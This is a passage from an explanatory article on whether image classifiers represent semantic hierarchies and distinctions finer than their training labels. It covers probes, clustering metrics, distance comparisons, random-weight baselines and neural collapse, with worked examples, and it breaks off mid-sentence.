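# Semantic hierarchy and untrained object concepts in image classifiers

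## Labels, layers and objects without a label

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "volleyball". Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. People collect photographs and give each one a label, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights until the network's outputs mostly match the labels.

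A photograph labeled "dog" also shows a particular breed, and perhaps a sofa or the dog's owner. A classifier trained with such labels isn't taught to distinguish breeds or owners, but its internal representations may do so anyway. They may also place beagles nearer to wolves than to trucks. A semantic hierarchy arranges categories as a tree, with similar meanings on nearby branches. Researchers have studied for more than a decade how much of such a hierarchy a classifier contains and how far it extends beyond the labels.

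### From pixels to a penalty

The network receives a photograph of a beagle as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (the strengths of red, green and blue). A thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels becomes 3,072 numbers, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks, becomes 150,528.

A layer turns one list of numbers into another. The first layer works on the pixels, and each later layer works on the output of the one before it. The numbers a layer computes are its activations, and the full list for one image is the layer's representation of that image. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) trains InceptionV3, a network with 159 layers and 23 million weights, on several sets of labels. The network's penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, reduces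 each photograph to 2,048 numbers.

The final layer is much simpler than what comes before it. It holds one list of weights per class, and it scores a class by multiplying that list with the penultimate representation, number by number, and adding up the products. If h is the representation and wₖ the weights for class k, the score is the inner product zₖ = wₖ · h. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

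pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training usually measures how wrong these probabilities are with the cross-entropy loss, which for one photograph is −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the labels are dog, cat and truck, and the beagle gets scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41. Raising the dog score to 4 lowers the loss to 0.07.

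The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the rate at which the loss changes with each score is the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. In the example, that gives −0.33 for dog, 0.24 for cat and 0.09 for truck. Training therefore raises the dog score and lowers the other two by working back through the layers and adjusting every weight that contributed to the scores. The inner layers have no separate targets, and their weights change only because of errors in the scores, which is why *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) treats the features a network extracts as heavily dependent on the labels.

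### What the loss leaves open

Suppose the network has ten labels, one of them "dog", and the training photographs with that label include both beagles and poodles. Does the loss reward the network for telling the two breeds apart?

The loss depends on the representation only through the ten scores, each of which is computed from its own list of weights. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, ten lists can cover at most ten independent directions, so a representation can move along at least 2,038 others without changing any score. If beagles and poodles differ only along those directions, the loss is the same as if their representations were identical, so it neither rewards nor penalises the difference.

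Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, reach the same point from the other side, by asking what a network gains when the labels do name the breeds. Call labels that name broad categories (superclasses, such as dog) coarse, and labels that name the narrower categories inside them (subclasses, such as beagle) fine. They show that the loss on fine labels splits into two parts:

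fine loss = coarse loss + intra-class loss

If a network with fine labels gives an image of a beagle the probabilities beagle 0.5, poodle 0.3 and cat 0.2, its fine loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. The total probability of dog is 0.8, so the coarse loss is −log 0.8, or 0.223. The remaining 0.470 is the intra-class loss, which comes from the probability given to poodle instead of beagle. Coarse labels remove this term without adding one of the opposite sign.

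Coarse labels can fail to help a network tell breeds apart even when it has a separate output for each breed. *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (2024) considers a network whose breed probabilities add up to the probability of "dog". The loss has the same gradient for every breed under that label, so it helps the network separate dogs from cats but not beagles from poodles.

But the loss is only one part of training. The random starting weights, the architecture, the way training adjusts the weights step by step and the usual penalty on large weights also help determine which of many equally good solutions a network reaches, and they may affect whether it separates breeds. Papers differ on whether networks are likely to learn distinctions finer than their labels. *Intraclass clustering* (2021) observes that classes in standard datasets usually consist of several clusters, and suggests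 that networks may learn to extract these without being explicitly trained to. *Preserving Fine-Grain Feature Information in Classification via Entropic Regularization* (Baena, Drumetz and Gripon, 2022) warns that cross-entropy on coarse labels can overfit to the coarse distinction and lose the fine one. In neural collapse, all images with one label tend to reach nearly the same penultimate representation late in training. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) contrasts this tendency with the structure of the images themselves.

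### Three ways to lack a label

An untrained object concept is a kind of object that no training label names. An object can lack a label in three quite different ways, though people tend to discuss them as if they were the same.

Beagles labeled "dog" are a *merged subclass*. The network trains on many beagles, usually in the middle of the picture, and their labels are all correct but too broad.

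An *unlabelled object* appears in the training images, but their labels name something else. A human face in a photograph labelled "barber chair" is an example. Such objects are very common in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind most of the research. Its pictures came from web searches, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes how the annotators only had to confirm that the named object was present. Anything else in the picture was left unlabelled. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) found 562,626 faces in 17% of 1.43 million photographs, although only three of the 1,000 classes are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player).

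An *absent class* is a kind of object that appears in none of a network's training images and so has no influence on its weights. If a network trained without elephants is shown one, it still has to spread its probabilities over the labels it has, so it will answer with a label such as "horse" or "truck". That answer doesn't show whether the network represents elephants differently from horses.

A network might well separate one of these and not another, because training affects them differently. With beagles, the loss rewards the network for detecting something about the animal, though that may not include the breed. The loss rewards detecting a face only so far as the face helps to predict the label. Yang, Yau and their co-authors found faces in 59% of the photographs of clothing and 48% of those of musical instruments, but in fewer than 2% of those of birds or insects, so a network that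 detected a face could rule out a lot of birds. When they blurred every face and trained networks afresh, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Other cues can therefore mostly replace faces, though a network trained on the intact photographs may still use them. The loss doesn't reward detecting the elephant, even indirectly, so anything that sets it apart must come from features that the network learned for other objects.

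The last two cases are easy to confuse. A class can be missing from the label set but present in the photographs, as faces are, and an animal with no label may appear in the background of a photograph of something else. A researcher who calls a class absent therefore has to check the images as well as the label list.

### Where the labels come from

Most label sets in this field derive from WordNet, which Miller (1995) presented as a lexical database for use by computer programs. WordNet groups English words into sets of synonyms and links the sets by how their meanings relate. For nouns, the important relation is "is a kind of". A sugar maple is a kind of maple, a maple is a kind of tree, and a tree is a kind of plant. Most nouns have only one such parent, so the links form a structure close to a tree.

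ImageNet organises photographs by the WordNet hierarchy. By August 2014 it had 14.2 million photographs in 21,841 synonym sets. Most "ImageNet classifiers" use only the subset described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). This subset has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training photographs and one label per photograph, and none of its classes is an ancestor of another. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to make the contest harder by requiring finer distinctions, and the label set has included 120 breeds since.

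Peterson and colleagues point out that ImageNet's labels split dogs into breeds but never group them as dogs. For a standard ImageNet classifier, this reverses the beagle problem, because the labels name the subclasses but not the superclass. If all the breeds end up close together inside such a network, a shared "dog" label can't be the reason.

The two CIFAR datasets are much smaller, and they are popular for experiments because training on them takes little computation. Krizhevsky describes both in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It has no hierarchy, so researchers who want coarse labels have to create their own. Pirovano and colleagues separate animals from vehicles in some of their experiments, while Yang, Steinhardt and Hu pair classes without regard to meaning, so that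 airplane shares a label with dog, and cat with ship. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 600 images and a built-in hierarchy. Each image has a fine label and a coarse one, and each of the 20 superclasses contains five classes. The superclasses are rough groupings. "Large carnivores" (bear, leopard, lion, tiger, wolf) seems coherent, but "vehicles 2" includes both lawn-mowers and rockets.

Similarity of meaning and similarity of appearance can come apart like this in WordNet too. "Umbrella" and "roof" are siblings there, since both are coverings, and a network that failed to group them could hardly be blamed. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, list two more defects: equal depth in the tree does not mean equal specificity (the branch under "dog" is 25 times the size of the one under "cat"), and some nodes have several parents. They rearranged the ImageNet part of WordNet by hand so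 that siblings share visual features and nodes at one level are about equally specific. "Covering" disappeared. From the new tree they cut four tasks, in which the superclass is the label:

| BREEDS task | Superclasses | Subclasses in each | Examples of superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | mammal, appliance |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | fruit, carnivore |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | ape, bear |
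| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | fence, ball |

To check its rearranged categories, BREEDS showed people two unnamed groups of photographs and asked them to sort new photographs into one or the other. People did better with the BREEDS groups than with groups taken directly from WordNet, which is decent evidence that the rearranged categories are visually coherent.

BREEDS can supply two of the three kinds of untrained concept. Santurkar and colleagues built it to study absent classes. They train a network on half the subclasses of each superclass and test it on the other half. For example, a network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, use BREEDS to study merged subclasses. They train the network on every subclass with only the superclass labels, then look for the subclasses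 in its representations.

Labels can come from a trained network instead of from people. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) take a trained network's representations of the ImageNet photographs, find the direction along which they vary most, and split the photographs into two classes at the median. Splitting along the next direction as well gives four classes, a third split gives eight, and so on up to 64. They then train new networks on those classes.

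### Two ways to learn "dog"

Nguyen and Kornblith describe two ways a network can learn to label both beagles and poodles as "dog". It can learn only the features that the subclasses share, or it can learn separate features for each subclass and combine them into the superclass at the end.

Suppose the penultimate layer has only two activations. Under the shared-feature strategy, the first activation responds to a dog-like muzzle, so beagles and poodles both have the representation (1, 0), and the final layer gives "dog" the weights (1, 0). Under the separate-feature strategy, one activation responds to beagles and the other to poodles, so their representations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the weights for "dog" are (1, 1). Every dog gets a "dog" score of 1 in both networks, so the cross-entropy loss is the same, even though only the second network's penultimate layer distinguishes the breeds.

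There is reason to expect a network to favour shared features when they exist, because they appear in more of the training images. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) calls learning both kinds of feature the "arduous route" and learning only the common ones a shortcut. In its example, ear shape separates most cats from most dogs and appears in many pictures, while the mark of a single breed appears only in pictures of that breed. With 120 equally common breeds, a feature that all dogs share would appear 120 times as often as a feature peculiar to one breed, so training would have 120 times as many chances to strengthen it. Breed labels remove this disadvantage, because within the class "beagle" the beagle's own features are as frequent as the general dog ones. The follow-up, *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*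 (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024), proves a version of this for a two-layer network and idealised images.

The argument assumes that the classes under a label share a feature the network can find. Pirovano and colleagues note that wheels or paws are enough to separate vehicles from animals, without telling cats from dogs. If one label covers both airplanes and dogs, they share no obvious feature, and a network has little choice but to learn each and combine them. Many real superclasses fall between these cases. In the CIFAR-100 superclass "vehicles 2", wheels or tracks would cover four of the five classes, but the rocket would need its own features.

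The two strategies give the same answers on ordinary photographs, so a network using either one can score well on a standard test. They give different answers on unusual pictures, such as a close-up of fur with no ears or muzzle in the frame. A network that has learned only the features dogs share can't find any of them in that picture, but one that has also learned what a poodle's coat looks like can still classify it as "dog".

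## How hidden representations are measured

Accuracy on ordinary photographs can't show whether a network has learned each breed or only what dogs share, so researchers examine its representations. They can train a second classifier to predict the breed from a layer's representations, group the representations without labels, compare distances between classes, or draw a map of them. These methods measure different properties, so a layer can score well on one and badly on another.

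### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a layer's representation as its input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, because they measure the network without changing it.

To test whether a network trained on the label "dog" also represents breeds, a researcher freezes its weights, feeds it photographs of dogs whose breeds are known, and records the representations at one layer. The researcher then trains a probe to predict the breed from these representations and measures its accuracy on new photographs. The probe has the same form as the network's final layer, with one list of weights per breed and a softmax. In the earlier example with two activations, no probe can separate beagles from poodles in the shared-feature network. In the separate-feature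 network, where beagles are (1, 0) and poodles are (0, 1), a probe with the weights (1, −1) separates them perfectly.

A linear probe has to be tested on new photographs because, with 2,048 activations, it can fit almost any labelling of up to 2,049 photographs, including a random one. The problem is worse in early layers, which have more activations. Alain and Bengio note that the first layers of Inception v3 have a few million, and they suggest using a random subset of them or averaging each feature over all positions in the image. In the last block of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, averaging reduces 100,352 activations to 2,048.

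Alain and Bengio mostly probed for the labels the network had trained on. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on ImageNet's 1,000 classes fell from 0.99 at the pixels to 0.51 about three quarters of the way through the network and 0.31 at the last block. They point out that the same procedure works with other labels, and later researchers use it this way to look for untrained concepts.

A rising curve like this means that information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use, not that the network adds any. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it can't contain more information about the photograph than the pixels did. A successful breed probe therefore shows that breed is easy to read at that layer. If the probe fails, the layer may still contain breed information that a classifier with curved boundaries might find.

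### What the probe learns for itself

A probe learns the distinction from labels, so its accuracy partly reflects its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's representation of it. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could learn these labels only by memorising words. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

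A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which has meaningless labels. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second did nearly as well on the meaningless labels, which is a good reason to keep probes linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the test of whether high accuracy comes from the representation.

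*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the control-task check assumes a representation can't contain anything that helps with random labels. A language model represents which word it is reading, and the control task requires nothing more. The paper's own probing method scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

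Control tasks also need some adapting for photographs. Words recur, so a probe can memorise the random label given to "run" in training and use it again in the test. If every photograph gets its own random breed, no probe can beat chance on new photographs, so the control is of little use. The greater danger with images is that something else in the photograph varies with the breed. If most of the beagles are on grass and most of the poodles are indoors, a probe can score well by detecting grass.

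*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where a state's position in a chain of reasoning helps predict its label. It trains a control probe on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, so that the probe can use position but nothing else. An image study could similarly shuffle breed labels among photographs with similar backgrounds. If a probe trained on the real labels did better than the control, the difference would have to come from something other than the background.

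Even a selective probe may find information that the network never uses. Researchers can test whether the network uses it with an intervention, in which they change the representation and check whether the output changes. At the penultimate layer, moving a representation by an amount a along a direction v changes the score of class k by a(wₖ · v), where wₖ is that class's list of weights.

In the separate-feature network, the weights for "dog" are (1, 1) and the probe's direction is (1, −1). Their inner product is zero, so changing a beagle's activations into a poodle's along that direction doesn't change the "dog" score. But setting the first activation to zero lowers a beagle's "dog" score from 1 to 0 and has no effect on a poodle's. The network uses the feature that detects beagles without using the difference between the breeds, so relying on one intervention alone could have led to the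 wrong conclusion.

If a network distinguishes between breeds but doesn't use the distinction, that still shows it separates breeds, but it doesn't explain how the network recognises dogs.

### Clustering within a superclass

Clustering finds groups without using labels, which are needed only afterward to score the result. Nguyen and Kornblith use it to look for merged subclasses in networks trained on BREEDS superclasses. They cluster each superclass separately because clusters of the whole dataset could simply reproduce the superclass labels the network had learned.

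They first divide each representation by its length, so that only its direction counts. Then they apply Ward linkage, which starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters until the chosen number remains. At each step it picks the pair whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between images and their cluster centres. For clusters A and B with centres μ_A and μ_B, the increase is

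|A||B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

where |A| is the number of images in A. Two single images at distance 1 cost 0.5 to merge, while two clusters of ten whose centres are equally far apart cost 5. Ward linkage therefore tends to absorb stray images early and to leave clusters of similar size.

The choice of clustering method can decide the result. Nguyen and Kornblith compared several methods on the penultimate layer of VGG-16, an older 16-layer network. They scored each method by purity, the share of images that belong to the most common subclass in their cluster. With four equally common subclasses, purity can't fall below 0.25. Ward linkage reached 0.36 to 0.38 on three datasets, and the popular k-means method did about as well. Single linkage, which merges the clusters with the closest pair of members, stayed at about 0.27. A researcher who used only single linkage would have concluded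 that the layer contained almost no trace of the subclasses.

Researchers must also choose the number of clusters. Nguyen and Kornblith set it to the number of subclasses multiplied by a factor between 1 and 10, because a subclass may itself consist of several groups, such as close-ups and distant views.

### Scoring the clusters

Five beagles and five poodles might fall into two clusters, one with four beagles and a poodle and the other with one beagle and four poodles. Eight of the ten dogs belong to their cluster's majority breed, so purity is 0.8. That is only 0.16 above 0.64, the average purity of random splits into two groups of five.

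Mutual information measures how much knowing a dog's cluster reduces uncertainty about its breed. With equal numbers of the two breeds, that uncertainty starts at 1 bit. Once the cluster is known, it falls to −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is only 0.28 bits.

Both scores have the same flaw. If every dog is its own cluster, each cluster is perfectly pure, so purity is 1, and the mutual information is the full 1 bit. But nothing has been grouped. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this:

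AMI = (MI − E) / (M − E)

Here MI is the mutual information, and E is its average when the dogs are shuffled at random among clusters of the same sizes. M is the average of two entropies, the bits needed to identify a dog's breed and the bits needed to identify its cluster. In the two-cluster example, E is 0.09 and M is 1, which gives an AMI of 0.21. With ten single-dog clusters, the mutual information is still 1 bit after any shuffle, so E equals MI and the AMI is 0.

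The adjusted Rand index (ARI) makes the same kind of correction but counts pairs. The ten dogs in the example form 45 pairs, of which 20 share a breed, 20 share a cluster and 12 share both. Chance would give 20 × 20 / 45, or 8.9, pairs that share both, and a perfect match would give 20, so the ARI is (12 − 8.9) / (20 − 8.9), or 0.28. It equals the mutual information here only by coincidence.

| Clusters of the ten dogs | Purity | Mutual information (bits) | AMI | ARI |
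|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten together | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 + 1 and 1 + 4 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Ten clusters of one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Five beagles, five poodles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ARI can also compare two clusterings. Nguyen and Kornblith trained the same network three times from different random starting weights. The AMI at each layer was very similar from run to run, but the ARI between the runs' clusters was low at most layers, so the networks had grouped different images together.

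Suppose a second network also produces one cluster of four beagles and one poodle and another of one beagle and four poodles, but misplaces a different beagle and a different poodle. Both clusterings have an AMI of 0.21 with the breeds, but the ARI between them is −0.08, slightly worse than chance. When AMI is low, the particular clusters found in one network are therefore weak evidence about the clusters in another.

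### Where probes and clusters disagree

Nguyen and Kornblith also trained probes to predict the subclasses at each layer of a ResNet-50 and compared the results with the clustering scores. Probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth. Clusterability, measured by purity and AMI, rose overall but fluctuated between neighbouring layers.

Clustering can miss a concept that a probe detects without error. For example, a layer might have two activations, one equal to −1 for beagles and 1 for poodles, the other equal to −5 for dogs lying down and 5 for dogs standing up. A probe can predict the breed perfectly from the first activation. But Ward linkage with two clusters separates the dogs by pose, because the poses are farther apart than the breeds. With equal numbers of each combination of breed and pose, the purity for breed is 0.5, no better than a single cluster. With four clusters, purity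 rises to 1.

In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a thesis completed in 2022, Doimo (2025) found a similar mismatch using density-peak clustering, which counts two groups as separate only if there is a sparsely populated region between them. Doimo applied this method and linear probes to ResNet152's representations of 90,000 ImageNet photographs. The probes' accuracy at telling animals from objects rose almost linearly through the network and levelled off around layer 124, but the clusters' ARI didn't rise above zero until about that layer. Doimo explains that a probe can use labels to divide the data even where the density is uniform.

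The best training loss can also depend on whether representations are measured by linear classification or by clustering. Nguyen and Kornblith clustered new datasets using networks that differed only in their loss or regularisation. Earlier work had found that linear classifiers were most accurate on new tasks when the network was trained with plain softmax cross-entropy. Several alternatives were better for clustering, including sigmoid cross-entropy and dropout, which switches off random activations during training.

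Papers that use only probes tend to report more untrained concepts, and report them earlier in a network, than papers that use only clustering. Both approaches are valid, but probes are the better test of whether a network has kept a distinction, while clustering shows whether the distinction is prominent enough to find without knowing it in advance.

### Distances between classes

Representational similarity analysis is the usual tool for measuring whether a network represents beagles as nearer to wolves than to trucks. Neuroscientists developed it to compare patterns of brain activity with computer models. A brain and a network have no activations in common, so the method compares the distances between representations within each system.

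*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) used representational similarity analysis to compare networks with a brain region involved in recognising objects. For each of 49 objects, the researchers averaged the representations of its images. The dissimilarity of two objects was 1 minus the correlation between their averages, which gave a 49 by 49 table. Such tables are symmetric, so only the numbers on one side of the diagonal are needed. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) compares two networks by the Spearman correlation between these numbers, which depends only on the order of the dissimilarities.

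The second table can use distances from any source. *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced* (2024) compares a network's distances with distances between the meanings of image captions, and separately with distances between maps of what stands out visually. Researchers can use distances in WordNet to test for a semantic hierarchy.

A network's distances can correlate highly with the tree without reflecting its finer levels. In a simplified tree with four classes, beagle and poodle are 1 apart, each is 2 from cat, and truck is 3 from all of them. Suppose one network puts beagle and poodle 0.2 apart, the dogs 0.5 and 0.6 from the cat, and the truck 0.7 to 0.9 from the animals. These distances follow the tree, and their Spearman correlation with it is 0.93. Suppose a second network puts all three animals 0.3 apart and the truck 0.8 from each. It doesn't place beagles any closer to poodles than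 to cats, yet its correlation is 0.95. Separating animals from vehicles is enough for a high score, so a claim about finer levels needs a separate comparison among the animals.

Since siblings in WordNet don't always look alike, a low correlation may mean only that the network groups things by appearance.

Averaging is another limitation, because two breeds can have different average representations even if the representations of most of their images overlap. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) treats large distances across a category boundary as a sign that a system is sensitive to the category, and small distances within a category as a sign that it ignores the differences there. Checking both requires a table built from individual images.

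### Maps in two dimensions

Papers often show a layer as a scatter plot in which each dot is an image. The two most common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, start from each image's nearest neighbours. They then arrange the dots so that neighbours attract and other points repel (Bacry, Devaux and Jardin, 2026, *CAESAR*).

In t-SNE, the closeness of image j to image i depends on exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²), where d is their distance in the layer. The method adjusts the width σᵢ separately for each image until every image has about the same effective number of neighbours. If all distances shrink by a factor of 1,000, the widths shrink with them and the map stays the same.

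Suppose beagles lie within 0.001 of one another, as do poodles, the two breeds are 0.01 apart, and the nearest cat is 10 away. With many photographs of each breed, the widths shrink until they cover mostly dogs of the same breed. The map can then show a wide gap between beagles and poodles, although the actual distance between them is a thousandth of the distance from dogs to cats. This matters especially for networks close to neural collapse, where images with the same label have nearly identical representations.

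The gap between the breeds on the map is real, because they are separate relative to their own spread, but the map can't show how small the separation is. Purity and AMI can't show this either, since Ward linkage gives the same clusters at any scale. Reporting the distance between breeds in the original layer, alongside the spread within a breed and the distance to other classes, would show it.

Maps can still be useful for finding groups. Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026) warn in *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* that t-SNE can distort distances between distant clusters. Those distances don't matter for sorting photographs by species, and the paper's best fully unsupervised method clusters a t-SNE map. The map was made from DINOv3's representations of 200 photographs of each of 60 species. DINOv3 is a network trained without labels. HDBSCAN, a method that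 finds dense groups and sets outliers aside, then recovered the species almost perfectly, scoring 0.943 on V-measure, which has a maximum of 1.

### Networks with random weights

An untrained network can already separate some classes. Similar photographs tend to produce similar activations even when the weights are random, so the activations preserve some differences in colour or texture. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of a small network for handwritten digits cut a probe's error from 8% to 2% before training.

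The effect is smaller but still present on harder tasks. The notes *Deep Clustering* quote a result in which a small nonlinear classifier reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet using the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, with random weights. Guessing gives 0.1%. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) tests random networks on finding photographs of the same building. They scored 6.9 on pictures of Oxford and 22.0 on pictures of Paris, compared with 72.4 and 81.5 for networks trained on ImageNet labels.

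The baseline also depends on the architecture. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) trained probes on data from particle detectors. ResNet and PointNet networks with random weights both did far better than a naive classifier. Training then helped ResNet more than PointNet, whose random version was already very effective on one of the tasks.

A breed probe's 70% accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy of the same probe on a random-weight network of the same design. If that baseline is 65%, training on "dog" has added little. If it is 50%, which is chance for two equally common breeds, all of the improvement over chance comes from training. Researchers should always report this baseline for probes, clustering and distance comparisons.

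The problem also occurs with newer methods. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into simpler features. They found that, in many settings, automatic interpretability scores for those features were similar for trained and random language models. They too call for routine random baselines.

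### Finding the level of detail

Nguyen and Kornblith knew that each superclass had four subclasses. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to infer the number of subclasses from the representations when it is unknown.

A common criterion is the silhouette score. For each image, let a be its average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart. Bacry and colleagues build a hierarchy of clusters by linking each image to its nearest neighbour, merging the linked images and repeating the process with the resulting clusters. They keep the level with the highest average silhouette score. This method gave 21 clusters on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 and eight on STL-10, which has ten classes.

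Before clustering, however, their method trains another network to pull neighbours together and push other images apart. On the CIFAR-100 superclasses, this raised normalised mutual information from 29.6 to 61.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. The gain is useful for sorting images, but the higher score is misleading as a measurement of the original network because the method altered the layer before measuring it. The lower score better reflects the original representation.

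There is also probably no single correct level. Ma (2026), in *LevelFirst*, points out that a method that uses only the photographs in CIFAR-100 and returns one grouping can't match both the fine and the coarse labels. In Ma's method, a vision-language model proposes general and specific names for groups of images, such as "truck" and "fire truck", and the user says whether the specific ones count as one kind or several. Three such questions and seven about merging pairs of groups gave an ARI of 49.3 (out of 100) on the 20 coarse labels, compared with 32.5 for ten questions about pairs. The two approaches scored nearly the same on the fine labels. Ma simulated the user's answers from the labels, so real users may do worse.

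Other methods keep clusters at several levels of detail. EVōC, which Bot, McInnes and Aerts described in 2025, does this by combining ideas from UMAP and HDBSCAN. *InfoTaxa* (2026) clusters photographs using frozen networks and compares the result with the biological order, family, genus and species. Using several levels suits the study of semantic hierarchies better than searching for one best number of clusters, since a layer may match families well but species badly.

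Most of these methods assign each photograph to one cluster, so they can't separate a face from the rest of a picture of a barber chair. *Discovering Semantic Granularities in Images through Clustering of Pretrained Visual Representations* (Dai, 2026) instead clusters the positions within a single image. Dai combines several deep layers of EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network, and varies the number of clusters. In one picture of a person painting, three clusters were enough to separate the person from the surroundings. To judge whether a layer supports several levels of granularity, Dai calculates the share of positions with a silhouette above 0.7 and checks that it stays high as the number of clusters changes. Dai acknowledges that regions that merely look alike can also pass this test.

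*Cluster Paths* (2025) adds clusters until more clusters no longer improve the match with the network's decisions. This makes sense for explaining the decisions, but it is a poor way to look for merged subclasses. If the network labels both beagles and poodles "dog", putting them in separate clusters can't improve the match.

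## Theory: when a network should keep or lose distinctions it was not taught

A network trained on coarse labels such as "dog" may or may not learn to separate beagles from poodles, and theorists have tried to predict which will happen from how training proceeds. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because their theories rest on different assumptions about what photographs with the same label have in common.

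### Neural collapse

Practitioners often keep training a classifier after it labels every training photograph correctly, since the loss can still fall as the probabilities it gives the correct labels approach 1. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how the penultimate layer changes at this stage. They trained 480 networks of three designs on seven datasets, including ImageNet. As training went on, the layer's representations of images in each class gathered around their average, the class mean, and the class means became nearly equidistant from one another. The final layer's weights for each class also lined up with that class's mean, and the network came to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean.

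To track how tightly the classes gathered, they used the ratio

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around their common centre, and C is the number of labels. The pseudo-inverse (†) divides by the between-class variance in the directions where the class means differ and drops every other direction. The trace (Tr) sums the results.

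With a single activation, the formula is ordinary division. If the dog mean is 1 and the truck mean is −1, the between-class variance is 1. If the activation has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class, the within-class variance is 0.01. Dividing 0.01 by 1, and then by the number of classes, 2, gives a ratio of 0.005. Neural collapse means this ratio tends to zero.

Breeds can remain distinct even when the ratio is very small. For example, the beagles might cluster around 1.01 and the poodles around 0.99, each with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the trucks vary about as much as the dogs overall, the ratio is about 0.00005, yet the breed means are 20 standard deviations apart.

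The ratio also leaves out any direction along which the class means do not differ. Ten class means can differ along at most nine directions, so in a layer of 2,048 activations the ratio leaves out at least 2,039. Beagles and poodles could be far apart along one of those even if the ratio were zero. Papyan and colleagues' formal definition is stricter than their measurement because it requires all within-class variation to vanish.

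### What full collapse would mean

If every image of a dog had exactly the same penultimate representation, no probe or clustering method could recover the breed, or any other subclass, from that layer, however different the dogs looked.

Full collapse would also remove the hierarchy among the labels. With C classes, the angle between any two class means, measured from their common centre, would have a cosine of −1/(C − 1), the widest equal spacing possible. If the labels were dog, cat and truck, the means would form an equilateral triangle, so dogs would be as far from cats as from trucks. Papyan and colleagues add that no two classes would be easier to confuse than any other two.

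Both predictions apply to the penultimate layer and, strictly, only to the training images. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that earlier layers also collapse, but more weakly, so a breed could disappear from the penultimate layer and still be readable a few layers earlier. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 didn't collapse on test images, but Yang and colleagues cite other work in which collapse extended to test images and even to new classes.

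### A proof without photographs

Most proofs of neural collapse use the unconstrained features model, which treats each image's penultimate representation as a list of numbers that training can set freely. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, study a version with squared error, in which training minimises

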